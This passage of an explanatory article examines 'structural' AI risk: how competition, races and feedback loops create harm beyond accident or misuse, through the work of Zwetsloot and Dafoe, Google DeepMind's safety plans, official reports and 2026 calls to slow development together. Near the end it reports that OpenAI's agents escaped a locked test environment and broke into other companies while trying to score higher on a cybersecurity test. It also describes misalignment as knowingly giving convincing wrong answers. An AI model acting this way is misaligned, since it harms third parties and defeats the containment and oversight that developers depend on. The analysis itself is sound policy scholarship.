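| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | Careful testing gave no sign of the problem |

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, could not see why calling a disaster an "accident" should excuse anyone. Three Mile Island is called a nuclear accident, and the presidential commission on it still assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also wanted to keep a way to distinguish disasters that developers want from those they don't, because newcomers tend to assume that talk of AI killing everyone means a deliberate act, even after repeated explanations. But he agreed that accident and misuse do not cover every existential risk. If two countries fight a war with advanced AI and humanity dies in the crossfire, the systems may have done what their designers intended, and neither country may have been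 a bad actor.

Shah made the opposite complaint, that "structural" sounds more like an excuse than "accident" does, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. When a problem with a company's deployed product is called an accident, people often ask why the company did not deal with it, as they asked Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers simply need to be more careful, even though incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

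The dispute is partly about the ordinary meaning of a word, and on that point Byrnes and Shah have the better case. Dafoe's 2020 essay had described accidents as harms that developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented. Krueger's worry about incentives is more substantial, but the legal scale doesn't address it, because the scale measures blame. Punishing a reckless manager may be fair, but it lowers the risk only if it changes what the next manager stands to gain. Rob Bensinger also objected that researchers who hear about "recklessness risk" and don't feel reckless may conclude that it has nothing to do with them.

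### Use in courses and scholarship

By this time the three-way division was being taught in talks and courses. In February 2022 *How could AI governance go wrong?*, an introductory talk to an effective altruism group in Cambridge, covered accidents, misuse and "structural or systemic risks". The speaker illustrated them with pictures of paper clips, some very bad men and a nuclear war. A commenter on Krueger's post had first come across the term in the 2019 essay, which was a reading for AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course on the dangers of artificial general intelligence. A participant's notes on the same course, *AGISF* (2023), list Dafoe's 2020 essay under week 7. The Handbook chapter was still in use in autumn 2025, when Kristian Repo reformatted it for that season's FAIS Governance cohort.

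Legal scholars often took the division for granted. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, states in one sentence that AI can cause "accident, misuse, and structural risks", citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the last. Schuett then writes that organisations need to manage these risks, and analyses an article of the EU's draft law that required individual providers to do so. That requirement fits structural risks poorly, because a provider can examine its own system and incentives but cannot end a race by managing its own risks well.

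*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists accidents, misuse and structure as sources of "distinct types of risk". It also lists Dafoe's four clusters and a separate six-part scheme. At Google DeepMind, Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2025) listed structural risks alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. Lists like these treat structure as a category, despite Clarke and Whittlestone's advice against doing so.

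Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a list of causes similar to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. It divides catastrophic risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs, and labels their causes intentional, "environmental/structural", accidental and internal respectively. The paper credits this scheme to a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and does not cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Its structural category is narrower than theirs, consisting mainly of military and commercial competition. It classes a company's weak safety culture as an organisational risk, while the 2019 essay would count it among the surroundings that lead to accidents. It also calls all four causes "proximate", whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe had turned to structure because they thought analysts paid too much attention to proximate causes.

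The difference is smaller when Hendrycks and colleagues discuss how the causes combine. In one of their examples, a race leads a company to save money on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and someone with malicious aims obtains it. The harm is misuse, made possible by a careless organisation under competitive pressure. To address the race, they propose safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI, which is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended.

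Their introduction includes a case that is difficult for the one-agent test. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American warships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its crew had no radio contact and did not know whether a war had begun. The captain and the political officer agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. Their agreement would have been enough on any other submarine there, but Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. His conduct made an enormous difference, although no one person had created the crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the escape to luck, and a structural analyst would ask how two governments had come to depend on it.

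## 2024 to 2026: structural risk at AI developers and in official reports

### Feedback loops

Zwetsloot and Dafoe described how AI changes people's incentives and how incentives change the way people build and use AI. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024, revised 2025), Kilian considers what happens when these two effects strengthen each other. Kilian adds feedback loops as a third category to two that Sam Clarke had suggested.

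| Kilian's class | Where the trouble starts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedent structural causes | Existing norms and pressures | Developers are used to sharing their work, so they release powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove |
| Antecedent AI system causes | What an AI system does or makes possible | Social media algorithms push users towards more extreme content and divide voters |
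| Deleterious feedback loops | Reactions to other people's reactions | Companies and states speed up their AI work because their rivals do |

In Kilian's account of the AI race, companies hurry to release new systems and may cut corners on safety. Governments see AI as a matter of national security and invest more, which intensifies the commercial race. American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips then led to a black market and sped up China's own chipmaking.

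A feedback loop can turn a small increase into a large one, but it can also make one side's restraint have a larger effect. In an invented example, one state adds 10 units to its AI spending, and it and its rival each respond to every unit of the other's increase with 0.8 units of their own. The increases of 10, 8, 6.4 and so on eventually add up to 50. If the first state responds with only 0.5 units, the total falls to 30, even though the rival's policy is the same. This is a bigger effect than the 2019 essay would lead readers to expect from a single actor, but there is no loop, and so no such effect, if the rival would spend the same amount regardless of what the first state does.

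Kilian concedes that the classes present a chicken-and-egg problem and that all structural risks involve feedback, so the third class overlaps with the other two. The evidence for the examples is also uneven. Kilian relies partly on what is "widely believed" about social media and elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor noted that researchers still disagree on this subject.

### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

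In April 2025 the idea reached a leading developer's own safety plans. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain how Google DeepMind means to avoid harms large enough to affect humanity as a whole. The first author is Rohin Shah, who had compared structural risks with misalignment in 2020, and Dafoe is one of the co-authors. They consider four areas:

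- **Misuse:** a user tells the AI to do harm, for example by helping to attack critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly does something its developer did not intend, such as giving convincing answers that it knows are wrong.
- **Mistakes:** the AI does harm without knowing it. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
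- **Structural risks:** harm comes from many people, organisations or AI systems interacting, and better conduct by a single person, or better alignment or safeguards in a single system, would not have been enough to prevent it.

The last definition applies the one-agent test to machines as well as people. It covers less than the 2019 essay did. The essay's Uber crash mostly falls outside it, since a more attentive operator might have been enough to prevent the death. If a race led a company to release a misaligned model, the harm would likewise count mainly as misalignment. Shah and colleagues say that the areas overlap and don't cover everything. They chose the areas to group problems with similar remedies.

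The paper then leaves structural risks out of scope because they are a much bigger category, in which each risk often needs its own approach, and because they are much harder for a developer to address, since they often call for new norms or institutions. Shah and colleagues add that some of their technical work will still help. For instance, if developers learn to train a model towards any target they choose, regulators can require models to meet standards that are hard to define precisely.

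These are good reasons to limit the scope of a technical paper, since a research team can't negotiate a treaty, but they are weaker reasons for a company to limit its attention in the same way. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had warned that when analysts concentrate on the last step before a harm, policymakers do too. Google DeepMind also takes part in the competition that Shah and colleagues set aside, and its executives decide how long to test a model before releasing it and which laws and standards to support.

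Shah and colleagues think very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favour safeguards that developers can apply quickly. But a short timeline is also a reason to start early on institutions, which take years to build. They partly acknowledge this: they call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and hope their paper will help build agreement on standards, so that competition does not cause a race to the bottom.

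In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out that an AI system that reliably does what its users want will also do so for users with terrible aims. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. If so, who controls such a system, and under what rules, matters more as alignment techniques improve. They conclude that good governance seems essential, along with technical measures such as robustness and AI control.

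### What Google expects of its rivals

Google also has a formal policy on severe risks from its most capable models, the *Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 2.0 (2025) stated that some safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, and that Google's own adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. Version 3.1 (2026) keeps the first statement but drops the second.

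Competitors still affect how much risk Google will accept. Under version 3.1, if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk. Both versions also allow Google to lower its recommended security for a model's weights (the learned numbers that someone would need to copy the model) if comparable models are already available. The example of such models changed from ones that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks, in version 2.0, to ones with weaker security, in version 3.1.

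This reasoning is sound for a single company but can fail for the industry as a whole. The table shows invented probabilities of a serious attack within a year when either of two companies might leave its model poorly protected.

| | Company B protects its model | Company B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A protects its model** | 1% | 10% |
| **Company A does not** | 10% | 11% |

If B's model is unprotected, A can truthfully say that leaving its own model unprotected adds only one percentage point to the risk. B can say the same about A. Both may find this acceptable, in which case the risk stays at 11%, although protecting both models would have reduced it to 1%. The one-agent test was meant to show why people need to act together, but a company can also use it as a reason not to act. Google recognises the underlying problem and writes that its security recommendations will be effective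 only if the whole field applies them.

Version 3.1 groups AI that speeds up AI research with misalignment, whereas version 2.0 had treated it as a kind of misuse. It warns that such AI could reduce society's ability to manage several kinds of AI risk, and it explicitly includes structural risks among them. Google sets two critical thresholds for a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches the lower one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the higher one when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

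Structural risks have no threshold of their own. The safeguards that apply at these two thresholds, such as stronger security, monitoring and alignment training, protect against theft, misuse and models that don't behave as intended. They would do little about a faster race between companies or states, which could happen even if every model were secure and behaved as its developer intended.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

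Official reports often use the word "systemic" where Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote "structural", but the two words don't mean quite the same thing. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They use "systemic" for risks that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. They discuss two such risks, the effects on jobs and the effects on people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

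Both are loosely examples of AI's effect on structure. The essay was most concerned with changes that push careful people towards dangerous choices, whereas Bengio and colleagues also count the direct effects of using AI. Their evidence on jobs is mixed. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no relationship between AI and overall employment, but others found that employment had fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. In one clinical study, doctors who had worked with AI for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.

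The one-agent test gives different results for these two cases. One employer that keeps hiring beginners will hardly change the prospects of a whole generation, but one hospital could protect much of its own doctors' skill by having them practise without AI. The second risk is widespread, but a single organisation can reduce its own part of it alone.

In the report's chapter on managing risk, Bengio and colleagues discuss structure's effect on AI. They explain that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and that countries face a similar trade-off. They list this as a market failure, not a risk in its own right. This is close to the perspective Clarke and Whittlestone recommended, because it treats competition as something that can worsen many different risks. But the essay's example of two defensive states alarming each other has no obvious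 place in the report's three categories. The report has no section on nuclear deterrence, and it covers cyberattacks under malicious use.

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, as Bengio and colleagues note, to refer to general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". A model that could help one terrorist make a biological weapon could therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act, while Bengio and colleagues would classify this as malicious use. Job losses caused by thousands of firms using many ordinary models fit their definition much better than the Act's, which concerns dangers from particular models.

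### How experts rate competition

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks over a five-year horizon. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. Experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The catastrophic level meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

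The experts considered one future in which organisations and governments carried on as before, and another in which they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Average severity out of 5, carrying on as before | Chance of catastrophe, carrying on as before | Chance of catastrophe, with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
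| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

Competition between developers or states was thus level with the most severe risks on average. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe at about 14% from governance failure and about 17% from misalignment. The misalignment figure was almost the same as the one for competition, which fits Shah's 2020 guess that structural risks and misalignment were about equally probable. However, Shah was thinking of existential catastrophe, and $100 billion in losses is a far lower threshold.

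The figures also can't be added up, because a disaster that followed from a rushed release could count under competition, dangerous capabilities and misalignment.

The fall from 16.6% to 7% is better evidence of what the experts expect from joint action than of what one careful developer could achieve, because the more hopeful future assumes that organisations and governments all make an effort. Getting them to do so is the hard part of a race, so the fall doesn't show that competition is one of the easier problems to solve. Saeri and colleagues described that future only briefly, so the experts may also have had quite different policies in mind.

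All of these probabilities are likely too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues note that such experts often give higher chances of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The ranking is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for competition (12.0% to 21.6%) overlaps with the intervals for the other three risks in the table.

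The experts held developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies most responsible for nearly all the risks. Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer that slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while everyone shares the benefit. Competition also gives developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules, so the two groups with the most responsibility could fail together.

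### Are structural risks from AI agents real yet?

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute collected 177,436 publicly available tools that let AI agents read data, analyse it or act on other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking action rose from 27% to 65% of tool use. The number of software packages that let agents make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

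Stein uses the same four types of risk as Google DeepMind and writes that structural risks from agents are "mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised". One possible example is a bank run, which could happen even if every agent did exactly what its owner wanted. Suppose that each of 1,000 customers has an agent with a 5% chance of withdrawing that customer's money on a given day. If the agents decide independently, about 50 will withdraw each day, and almost never more than 100. If they all run on the same model and react to the same news in the same way, the average is still 50, but all 1,000 withdraw at once on one day in twenty.

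One customer switching to a different AI agent would make no difference to such a run, but the developer of the shared model might be able to prevent it with a single update. Whether a danger passes the one-agent test can therefore depend on whether the agent considered is a customer or the developer. When many people rely on a few models, the developers of those models have unusual power to cause or prevent this kind of harm.

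Stein's remark is a judgement about the state of the evidence, and the study did not set out to test it. Counts of tools and downloads show what agents could do, but not whether their use has led to harm, and the data exclude companies' private tools. Stein also mentions that the job market for entry-level software developers may already be changing. The remark covers only harm from large-scale use of agents, not whether competition is already making AI developers less careful.

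### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026 employees of rival AI companies asked for help with that problem in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called on the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, all from companies building the most advanced models. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the number had passed 1,200 a day later. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, rather than an immediate slowdown.

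OpenAI endorsed the letter and offered to work on such tools with other developers, under the US government's lead. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that pacing will require companies, and eventually governments, to cooperate, and that it will be too late unless they lay the groundwork in advance. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe had similarly recommended starting during a time of relative calm.

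Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by July 2026 OpenAI's agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. He later added that developers might have to pace AI so society has time to "harden" against its new abilities.

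The pause shows that one company can stop when the danger comes from its own systems. Better containment at OpenAI would have been enough to prevent the break-ins, so they do not meet Google DeepMind's definition of a structural risk. If a company slows down to give society more time, however, rivals can use the delay to catch up, and society may end up with no more time than before.

A law that binds every developer could remove that problem. For example, an American law could require outside testing of the most advanced models, let the government block risky training, and make developers wait three months before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

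Such a law would fit the essay's claim well within one country, because it would impose the same wait on every American developer and none would fall behind the others by being careful. It would fit less well between countries, because an American law does not bind developers elsewhere. If a company built two such models a year, the waits would total six months. Researchers could do other work in the meantime, so the real delay would be shorter, but a country with a small lead might still refuse to accept it.

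When leading companies ask for rules of this kind, critics may suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable because large companies can afford tests and delays more easily than small ones, and a rule that slows everyone down may protect whoever is ahead.

A company might support such rules because it sincerely wants to be careful but fears rivals who aren't bound by them, or because it wants to keep newcomers out. The content of the law is better evidence of the company's motive than its support is. In the invented example, the government could block the leading companies' training runs, which would hurt them. The burden on smaller competitors would depend on how large a developer must be before the duties apply and on who pays for the testing.
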